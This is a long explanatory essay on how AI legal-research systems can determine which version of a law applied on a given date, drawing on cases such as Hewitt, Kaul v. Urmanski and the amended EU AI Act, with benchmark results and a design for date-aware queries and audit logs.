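An answer can be wrong even if the system extracts the right date, retrieves the version in force on that date and passes it to a model that follows it faithfully. A rule in a different act, a conflict with a later statute, a court ruling or an agency's order may determine whether the retrieved text decides the case, and each can do so without changing the provision's wording.

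This is a serious objection to treating point-in-time law as a lookup problem, because adding more dated versions to the database doesn't answer it. How much it matters in practice depends on whether someone can record the missing information in advance or a lawyer has to work it out for each case.

### Rules that stay in the amending act

Section 924(c) of Title 18 of the United States Code punishes people who possess a firearm while committing certain other crimes. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), judges once had to sentence even first-time offenders to "stacked" 25-year prison terms. The First Step Act ended this requirement in December 2018.

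Suppose someone committed such an offence in 2016, when the old version of section 924(c) and its harsher penalty were in force, and came up for sentencing in 2019. The new version governs, because section 403(b) of the First Step Act extends the milder penalties to earlier offences if no court had imposed a sentence by the day the act became law.

Section 403(b) is a transitional provision and isn't part of section 924(c). Such a provision doesn't change the wording of the section being amended, so it stays in the amending act, and readers of the consolidated section see it in a note at best.

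*Supreme Court Patches Small but Apparent Hole in the First Step Act* describes a harder case. A court sentences a defendant before the act, and in 2025 an appeals court vacates (cancels) the sentence for an unrelated reason. When the defendant returns for a new sentence, it is unclear whether the condition in section 403(b) is met, because a judge did impose a sentence before December 2018, but that sentence no longer has legal effect.

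The Supreme Court held that a sentence counts only if it still stands, so these defendants get the milder penalties. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hewitt v. United States*. The Fifth Circuit, which had upheld the sentences on appeal, then vacated them and ordered new ones.

A database that linked section 403(b) to section 924(c) would lead to the right penalty for the 2016 offence. It couldn't have settled the second case before June 2025, because nine judges reading the same text split almost evenly.

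### Software that looks for transitional provisions

Linking every transitional provision by hand would be slow. Vagnoni and Palmirani of the University of Bologna tested whether software can find these provisions in 15,286 EU regulations and directives from 2010 to 2020 (*Detecting Transitional Provisions in EU Legislation with Hybrid AI for Better Regulation*, 2025). EU drafters use standard phrases for timing, but one act can contain several dates, with exceptions for single articles.

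The software converts each act into Akoma Ntoso, the XML standard for legal documents, and looks for headings such as "Final Provisions" or phrases such as "shall enter into force". It then extracts dates, references and conditions, and classifies each provision as an entry into force, a start of application or a sunset clause, which ends a law's validity. It is meant to produce tags that a database could use to work out which text applied when.

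Vagnoni and Palmirani compared three methods for the extraction and classification. One used regular expressions, and another used spaCy, a software library that recognises dates and references in text. In the third, they gave the final part of each act to a language model with 14 billion parameters. They used the EU Publications Office's metadata as the correct answers and checked 200 random documents by hand.

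| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct dates | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 48.5% | about 5 minutes |
| spaCy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 31.2% | about 3 hours |
| Language model | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 32.6% | about 4 hours for 5% of the acts |

Precision (*P*) is the share of detected provisions that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of actual provisions that the software found. F1 combines them:

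F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The simplest method did best, but it still missed about three in ten provisions, and fewer than half of its dates were right. (The paper's text gives 46.0% for the dates, slightly below the figure in its table.) The paper also reports how accurately each method classified the provisions, but for spaCy and the language model these figures are identical to recall, so they may not be a separate measurement.

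The language model's low score is weak evidence against language models in general. The free service the researchers used limited the test to about 5% of the acts, the model was given only the end of each one, and it was small even by 2025 standards. Vagnoni and Palmirani judged it the best at handling retroactive provisions and multiple dates, but give no figures.

The text of some provisions doesn't give the date they take effect. For example, Regulation 2019/592 was to enter into force on the day after EU law ceased to apply to the United Kingdom. The official metadata can't properly represent such a condition either.

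The study's three categories are also narrower than the problem in *Hewitt*. Knowing when an act starts to apply doesn't settle whether it covers an offence committed earlier. The prompt asked the language model for conditions and exceptions, but the published scores don't measure whether it got them right. A program could therefore do well on this test and still miss the condition in section 403(b).

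### Repeal that no act records

Section 940.04(1) of the Wisconsin Statutes dates from 1849 and bans nearly all abortions. In 1973, *Roe v. Wade* overrode the ban by establishing a constitutional right to abortion, but the legislature did not repeal it. The old statute became relevant again in 2022, when the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, according to Civic Media's *Abortion legal under Wisconsin Supreme Court decision* (2025).

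The state's attorney general asked the courts to declare that the statute no longer banned abortion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed in *Kaul v. Urmanski* (2025), by four votes to three according to the State Democracy Research Initiative (2025). No act had expressly repealed the ban, but over 50 years the legislature had regulated abortion in such detail that the majority treated the newer laws as a substitute for the old one. American lawyers call this implied repeal, another name for tacit repeal.

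According to the attorney general's *Response Brief* (2024), a later law can repeal an earlier one by implication if the two directly conflict, or if later laws regulate the whole subject. Software might detect some direct conflicts, such as two different deadlines for the same application, but deciding whether 50 years of legislation have replaced an earlier law requires legal judgment.

Courts are also reluctant to find an implied repeal, because they assume that a legislature knows the existing law and because an implied repeal lets judges do what the legislature did not do expressly. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's summary of the ruling, *SCOW holds that statute criminalizing abortion cannot be enforced* (2025), quotes the majority giving these reasons. The majority called this a rare case where the arguments for repeal were strong enough, and three judges wrote dissents.

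The ruling is hard to record in a table of validity intervals. The majority relied on many laws taken together, so an editor has no obvious end date to enter. The majority also held that the legislature had repealed the section only "as to abortion", so deleting the whole section would remove more than the legislature repealed.

FindLaw's *Wisconsin Statutes Crimes (Ch. 938 to 951) § 940.04. Abortion*, a page on a free legal website, gives the section's text with a last-updated date of 1 January 2025, six months before the ruling. A search system that relied on this text alone could misstate the law even while quoting the section accurately.

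### Court rulings that leave the words alone

*Dobbs* concerned a Mississippi law, but it also changed the legal position in Wisconsin. A lookup for section 940.04(1) would return a ban for 2000, for 2023 and for the day after the Wisconsin ruling. But in 2000 *Roe* still overrode the ban, in 2023 the ban's status was disputed, and after the ruling it no longer applied to abortion.

A court can also limit when its ruling applies. Under an old common-law rule, an attack was homicide only if the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. Wisconsin's highest court abolished the rule in 2003, but only prospectively. If a reckless attack in 2000 led to a death in 2002, the old rule still protects the attacker from a homicide conviction. The section on second-degree reckless homicide doesn't mention the rule, so a reader can't tell from its text whether the rule applies.

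American courts more often apply a new ruling to cases already under way, so the date of a decision doesn't show by itself which events the decision governs.

The Wisconsin Legislature records the 2003 ruling in a note beneath several homicide sections of its official statutes, and the note includes the words "prospective application only". A developer who copies only the statutory text loses this information.

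### How citators record overruled cases

Prior and colleagues leave open whether their findings about German statutes apply in common-law countries, where court decisions bind later courts and a court can overrule its own earlier decisions.

To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated earlier ones. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters. Each entry lists the earlier case, the later case and the treatment, such as "followed", "distinguished" or "overruled". Symbols next to a case indicate negative treatment.

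For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989). A citator marks both as overruled and links them to *Payne*. Because the entry is dated, a historian studying the law of 1990 can disregard the overruling. De Martim's graph similarly records each change to a statute as a dated event with a source.

A warning symbol on a case can be too broad, because a later court may overrule the case on one point and leave the rest intact. The symbol may also be missing if a court departs from a precedent without naming it. Because Congress can override a decision by statute, a complete record has to include legislation as well as cases.

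### Can models recognise an overruling?

Someone has to read new decisions to keep a citator current. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes a task on identifying whether an excerpt from a judgment overrules an earlier case. The paper notes that tools that can identify such excerpts could help build legal databases.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested models on a harder task, using entire opinions. It used 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the court explicitly overruled the earlier case in the later one. The models received the full later opinion (median length about 17,600 words) and had to name every case it overruled. They also had to say whether the later case had overruled the earlier one (always true) and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one (always false).

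| Model | Named all overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Models can score high in the last column without any legal understanding, because a case can't overrule one that comes later. Yet in the open task, one model said that a 1914 decision overruled a 1925 case. Models also commonly gave incomplete answers, such as naming *Gathers* but not *Booth* as overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee*.

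Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to confirm an overruling were "unknown" answers, which it gave for 131 of the 236 pairs. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. For a citator, a wrong denial is the worse error because it leaves an overruled case looking valid, while a human editor can check an "unknown".

These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than an editor's work in one way, because every opinion in it overruled something. Only about 1% of Supreme Court cases in the past 20 terms did so, according to the Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026). At that rate, about 10 of every 1,000 new decisions would overrule a precedent. A program that caught 73% of them would find about seven, but if it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other decisions, it would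 add about 20 false alarms. The study that tested the models doesn't measure false alarms of this kind.

### Outdated authority in research tools

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Checking whether the cases existed would have exposed the error, but the same check would not catch an overruled case, because the case is real and its citation is correct.

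Commercial research tools retrieve documents before they answer, which should reduce invented cases. De Martim cites an evaluation by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, in which such tools still hallucinated on a substantial fraction of queries. Those tests took place in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current products. The overall hallucination rate also doesn't show how many errors involved overruled or superseded law.

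De Martim argues that retrieval has changed the typical error from inventing citations to citing real documents that are out of date or out of context. This is plausible, and it fits the Indian tests in which AI systems tended to give the law from before an amendment. But de Martim reports no measurements of his own.

A newer test suggests that web search alone doesn't solve the problem. For *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) turned summaries of 3,299 U.S. Supreme Court cases into short claims in everyday language. Models had to decide whether each claim was supported, refuted or overruled, and name the cases behind the answer. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labelled 60.0% of 500 test claims correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search.

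That difference is 13 claims and may be chance, but search clearly didn't help. Both scores are also poor, since always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. Putta and colleagues report that searches sometimes returned loosely related cases or cases outside the benchmark's list.

Only 43 of the test claims were overruled, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on them, and their labels are less certain than the others. To label them, the researchers had a language model look for contradictions between claims from different cases, then checked whether the newer case had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded". But these words normally describe what the Supreme Court did with the lower court's judgment, not with its own precedent. Human reviewers accepted 44 of 59 overruled claims, compared with about nine in ten of the others.

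GPT-4o had no citator in this test. A commercial tool with one could do much better if it checks every case before using it in an answer. If the tool only provides a link to the citator beside the finished answer, the lawyer still has to check the cases.

### Rules with their own timetable

Legislatures often leave details to a minister or an agency, whose rules can change while the statute stays the same. In Wisconsin, it is a crime to cause a death while driving with a detectable amount of a "restricted controlled substance" in the blood. The term covers most of the drugs on Schedule I, a list that the state's Controlled Substances Board can change. A driver's guilt may therefore depend on whether the board had added a particular drug before the crash, even though the text of the homicide section did not change.

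The Wisconsin Legislature includes the board's orders in its published statutes, so a system could answer the question from a dated copy of the whole collection. It would have to follow the references from the homicide section to the definition and then to the schedule, using the same date at each step. Other delegated rules, such as the French tax ceiling that the administration announces every year, appear in separate publications.

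The gap that delegated rules fill is the easiest to close, because those rules have their own texts and dates. The main difficulty is obtaining old versions, since databases often cover delegated rules less completely than statutes.

### Recording known events and flagging doubtful ones

De Martim replies that a search system doesn't have to resolve these questions itself. It should record changes that a legislature, court or other authority has recognised, and show them with the text. If someone has raised a conflict that no authority has settled, the system should show that too. Detecting such conflicts remains a task for legal experts and official bodies.

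In Wisconsin, such a record could have marked the abortion ban as overridden until 2022, disputed after the attorney general sued, and repealed with regard to abortion from July 2025. A system using that record would have warned a doctor who asked in 2023 that the law was unsettled, whereas one that treated every statute as valid until expressly repealed would have told her that the ban applied.

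This approach works well when a document records the change. It can link section 403(b) to section 924(c), an overruling decision to the precedent it overruled, and a court's finding of implied repeal to the affected statute. It can show a lawyer that there is a question about what section 403(b) means for a vacated sentence, but it can't answer that question.

Conflicts between statutes can go unnoticed. Wisconsin passed newer abortion laws while *Roe* overrode its old ban, so there was little reason to ask whether the newer laws had repealed it. A program could search for such overlaps, but later laws often overlap with earlier ones and courts seldom find an implied repeal, so lawyers would soon ignore a system that flagged every overlap.

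## How can a deployed system establish which law governs its answer or action?

In September 2026, a company asks a chatbot whether the EU's rules for high-risk AI already apply to its software for ranking job applicants. Most texts written before that summer give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, so a model trained on them may well answer yes. The right answer is no, because an amending law has moved the date to December 2027. To answer correctly, a system must have the current date, find the amendment and detect that it changes the starting date.

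A developer can leave these checks to the model or build them into the software. Building them in is safer, because the models in the Chinese study often chose the wrong law unless the prompt included a reminder about timing.

### Seven steps and the reasons for them

In the following procedure, the model interprets the question and ordinary code does the look-ups:

1. Read today's date from a clock and put it in the prompt. The model needs it to interpret words such as "now" or "last month".
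2. Identify the jurisdiction and every date in the facts. A rule can differ between England and Wales, and a case may have separate dates for an event, a notice and a ruling.
3. Choose a reference date for each rule and note the reason. The date of the events is the usual choice, but procedural rules typically follow the date of the decision.
4. Have a program fetch the version for that date, along with any transitional provisions and rules on when the law starts to apply. Comparing dates is trivial for a program, whereas models and similarity searches easily confuse near-identical versions.
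5. Check how current the source is. Editors can take days or months to work in an amendment, so the newest stored version may not be today's law.
6. Look for changes that the legislature has enacted but that haven't taken effect. The user may act on the answer weeks later.
7. State the version, the reference date and the time of retrieval in the answer, so that the reader can spot a wrong assumption.

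For the German tenant who objected by email to his notice, the answer might read: "Your email was enough. I applied section 574b of the Civil Code as it stood on 20 February 2025, the day you sent the email, and retrieved the text today, 5 December 2026." If he had sent the email in December 2024, he would see from the date that the answer doesn't fit his case.

Choosing the reference date still requires legal judgment, so this is where the model can do the most damage. Software can check that the chosen date appears in the facts, but it can't determine whether the date of the notice or the date of the objection is the right one.

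### Why the date must come from a clock

If the prompt contains no date, a language model can only guess one from its training data or from hints in the conversation.

In the tests by Nicolaysen and by Pęzik and colleagues, some models dated the end of their training data more than a year too early. These tests didn't measure whether models could give today's date, so they are indirect evidence, but a model that makes this mistake is likely to date the present too early as well. Even an exact cutoff date wouldn't show how much time has passed since then.

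A system needs the exact date because law can change overnight, and the time zone can matter too. When a new EU rule starts to apply at midnight in Brussels, a server set to California time will show the previous day for another nine hours.

### When to ask and when to decline

If the user leaves out a date or a place, the system should ask for it only when the answer depends on it. A program can often check this by fetching every version of the law that could apply. If someone asks about a blood sample taken in Germany "in 2017", the program finds two versions of section 81a, so the system should ask whether the police took the sample before or after 24 August. This check requires a complete list of versions and doesn't detect changes in case law.

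Sometimes asking the user won't help. The database may not go back far enough, or its editors may know of an amendment they haven't yet worked into the text. Lawyers may disagree about whether a later act has repealed the provision. The system should then decline to give a definite answer and explain what is missing. It can still show the last text it found, clearly labelled as possibly out of date.

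De Martim argues that an open refusal does less harm in law than a fluent answer based on the wrong version, because the user can see that something is missing. He accepts that ordinary search may be good enough for informal advice or exploratory research. That seems right for someone curious about an old statute, but the same person might use the answer to decide whether to appeal, and the system wouldn't detect this.

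### Official interfaces that accept a date

Several governments offer programming interfaces that let software request legal texts directly. An AI system can use one if its developer provides a tool that sends the request. A date means different things in different interfaces.

On legislation.gov.uk, a program can add a date to the web address of an act or section and receive the text for that date as XML. The web pages for past dates omit warnings about unapplied amendments, so a cautious developer would also request the latest version and check it for outstanding changes that took effect before the requested date.

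The eCFR interface accepts a date and the number of a title, one of the 50 subject divisions of US federal regulations, and returns the title's text as of that date in XML. A separate request returns the date up to which each title is current. A program can therefore do steps 4 and 5 with two requests, but only for dates since January 2017.

GovInfo, the US Government Publishing Office's collection of official documents, also accepts dates, but the dates refer to when the office issued a document or last changed its record. A request for June 2012 returns documents from that month, not the regulations in force then. Reconstructing those regulations from the yearly editions and the Federal Register is easy to get wrong because the volumes of a yearly edition have different revision dates.

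### Fixed operations on a legal graph

If a model writes its own queries to a legal database, it may leave out the condition on dates, and the query can then run without an error and return repealed law. De Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, therefore specifies a fixed set of functions for querying his graph of legal versions. The model chooses the functions and fills in their parameters, and the software runs them.

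He uses the example of someone asking for the opening clause of Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution as it stood on 20 May 2001:

1. The model plans the sequence of calls.
2. It calls `resolveItemReference` with the words "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution". The function returns a ranked list of matching provisions with confidence scores, and the model picks one.
3. It calls `getValidVersions` with the provision's identifier and the date. The software computes which version was valid on that day.
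4. It calls `getVersionTextUnits` with the version's identifier, and the software returns the Portuguese text.
5. The model writes the answer.

The text should include the right to housing but not the later right to food. The model could make mistakes when planning, choosing the provision or writing the answer. But once it has the right provision and date, the same request to the same graph always returns the same version. De Martim calls this "Probability Isolation", because it confines the model's unpredictable behaviour to a few steps that a person can inspect.

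Other functions retrieve the act that created a version, everything a given act changed, or the chapter and title a provision belongs to. Because the functions can only read data, hostile instructions hidden in a document are less likely to do damage than if the model could send arbitrary queries.

#### What happens if the model forgets the date

If the model omits the optional date in `getValidVersions`, the software uses the current system time. In the example, this would return today's Article 6, with food and transport, and nothing in the result would look like an error. The main text search instead covers all periods when it gets no date, so it can return a mixture of versions.

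A developer could fix this by making the date mandatory. De Martim suggests that a system could reject plans that omit a required date, ask a person to approve doubtful matches, and compare the finished answer with the retrieved text.

The function has another optional parameter, `observerTime`, which shows the record as it stood on an earlier day. For the market fee that rose retroactively, it would determine whether a query returns the old or the new amount.

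`getValidVersions` returns a list because a statutory text and an official interpretation of it can both be valid on the same day. The function doesn't decide which one controls the answer, so the model or a lawyer has to. The model may also skip a necessary call, such as one that would have found a binding court ruling. A log makes the omission visible afterwards, but preventing it requires a fixed sequence of calls or a program that checks for missing steps.

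### What tests have shown

The paper on these functions is a specification with worked examples, and it states that it reports no measurements. In his later survey, de Martim cites his own designs as proof that a system can combine legal structure, events, both kinds of time and fixed functions. He adds that no widely documented system yet meets all the requirements.

The closest measurements come from outside law. *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on records of messages between people. A model plans a sequence of up to thirteen kinds of operation, software checks the plan and carries it out, and the model reports the result. The software then compares the claims in the answer with the recorded results. Each system answered the 94 test questions three times, using the same small model with 14 billion parameters.

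| System | All questions | 13 questions about corrected records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operations (TGMS) | 40.8% | 89.7% |
| Model writes database queries | 15.2% | 0% |
| Similarity search | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Excerpts from the current network | 6.4% | 0% |

The last column covers errors that were later corrected in the database. Seven of its 13 questions are about what the record showed before the correction, and the three other systems couldn't answer those because they didn't keep the old entries. The result shows the value of storing both kinds of time, but it is weak evidence of how well the models planned. Without the 13 questions, the published figures imply about 33% accuracy for the fixed operations and 18% for generated queries, which is still a clear advantage, though most answers were wrong.

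Zhang also designed the operations and the questions together, and TGMS itself computed the reference answers, so the test favours TGMS. The test also doesn't cover choosing the reference date, which a legal question would require.

Planning seems to be the main bottleneck. In a separate run, accuracy rose from 13.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0% with 14 billion parameters and 62.8% with 32 billion, while the tested alternatives barely improved. Much larger models might do better.

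The check on finished answers reduced the number with an unsupported claim from 21 of 270 to none of 268, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. However, the same program blocked the claims and counted them. The zero shows that the block worked as designed, but the count would miss any error the program can't detect.

### The AI Act on two days in December

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), shows why a system needs more than the latest text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times until August 2027. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI, which includes the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

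The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III would have begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing those duties.

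| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems for intimate images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

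#### What an earlier model would say

A model whose training data ended in October 2025 would probably tell the recruitment company that its duties began on 2 August 2026. It would also list eight prohibited practices, while the amended act has ten.

If the training data ended in late June 2026, the model might also know Parliament's position, which matches the final law. But it couldn't know whether or when that text took effect. The new dates have been law only since 27 July.

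Web search helps only if it finds a recent page. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, points out that most guidance still described the old text when the amendment took effect. It also warns against summarising the change as a delay, because readers could then miss the two new bans.

The check for upcoming changes would have mattered most in late July. On 25 July, a correct look-up of the law in force still gave 2 August as the starting date for Annex III. Only a search of the Official Journal would have shown that an amendment published on 24 July would take effect before that date.

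#### Why the answers change overnight

The correct answers on 1 and 5 December 2026 are:

| Question | 1 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act ban launching an app made to undress people in photos without their consent? | Not yet, though other laws may | Yes |
| Must an image generator sold in the EU since May 2026 mark its output? | Not yet | Yes |
| Must an image generator launched in September 2026 mark its output? | Yes | Yes |
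| Do the high-risk duties apply to recruitment software? | No | No |

The first mistake can now cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to mark AI output can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A system that filters by date could still get the first question wrong on 1 December. The ban has been in the text of Article 5 since 27 July, but Article 113 delays its application until 2 December. A program that retrieves only Article 5 as in force on 1 December would have the right version but still report the ban as applicable a day early.

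De Martim's design includes a second function, `getApplicableVersions`, for this situation. It would leave the ban out of its results for 1 December if someone had recorded the date from which the ban applies. But that field is optional, and software may treat an empty one as meaning that a rule applies as soon as it is valid, in which case the function would wrongly include the ban.

Whether the ban applies depends on the system as well as the date. A general image generator falls under it only if producing such images is its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A careful answer on 5 December would therefore have to account for what the system does and how its provider prevents abuse.

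### Judging a past act and planning a new one

Suppose an inspector asks on 5 December about an undressing app that its provider withdrew completely on 30 November. The new ban doesn't cover that app, because the reference date is when the provider offered it. If a customer uses an undressing app bought in October to make an image on 5 December, the ban covers that use.

It is less clear whether a provider who launched the app in October breaks the ban just by leaving it online. The AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available for the first time, which this provider did before the ban applied. A system answering this question should point out the uncertainty instead of choosing an answer. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes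 amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A different date matters for high-risk systems. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of its recruitment software before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design after that date ends the exemption. An answer given in 2028 therefore depends on when the product first came onto the market and whether its design has changed significantly since the cutoff. If the AI system answering the question has only the date of the latest sale, it must ask the user for these facts. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

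An AI agent needs the law that will be in force when it acts. If an agent decides on 28 November to publish an app on 4 December, a look-up for 28 November could miss changes that take effect by 4 December. The agent should search for enacted changes that take effect by then and check again just before publishing, because the legislature may have acted in the meantime. For a past act, the reference date stays the same, but a correction or a retroactive law can still change what the record shows for that date.

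A person who reads an answer with a warning that the law is uncertain can consult a lawyer before acting, but a warning in an agent's report comes too late if the agent has already filed a form or published an app. An agent that can't establish which version of the law applies should therefore stop and ask a person before taking a step that is hard to reverse.

### What the log must hold

Someone may question an answer years later, after both the law and the database have changed. A reviewer then needs to find out whether the system misread the facts, chose the wrong date or relied on a faulty source. For that, the log should contain:

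- the question and the facts the system relied on, including any it assumed
- the clock reading and time zone
- the jurisdiction, the reference date and the reason for choosing it
- each request to the database, with its parameters, result and time
- the other provisions the system considered, with their confidence scores
- the exact text it used, the dates between which that text was valid and applicable, and the act that created it
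- how current the source was, and any warnings about missing amendments
- the result of the search for upcoming changes
- the model and software versions, and the final answer or action

De Martim points out that recording the system's requests isn't enough. A log entry can show that the system requested Article 113 on a certain date without showing which law gave the article its wording. If the log also names the amending act, a reviewer can see whether the system used the text of the AI Act from before or after the July 2026 change.

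The log should contain the text itself because a link may later lead to a corrected version. If storage is a problem, the developer can instead save a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if even one character did. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to check whether a copy of the text matches the one the system used, but has to get that copy from somewhere else.

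Zhang's system shows how software can repeat an old query. It keeps every change to the data in an append-only log, so it can rebuild an earlier state of the database. The repeated query must also exclude anything recorded after the original one. Suppose a system told the company on 10 July that the starting date was 2 August 2026. If a reviewer repeats the query and sees that the old schedule ended on 27 July, the answer looks careless, although the amending law didn't appear in the Official Journal until two weeks after the question. The reviewer can still use the log to check whether the system looked for pending changes and told the company that Parliament had already adopted the new dates.

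A reviewer who only compares an answer with the retrieved text won't notice if that text is the wrong version. The reviewer also has to check the reference date against the facts and the version against an independent record, such as the official gazette. Software can do part of this before anyone sees the answer, for example by holding back any answer whose log has no reference date or no check for upcoming changes.
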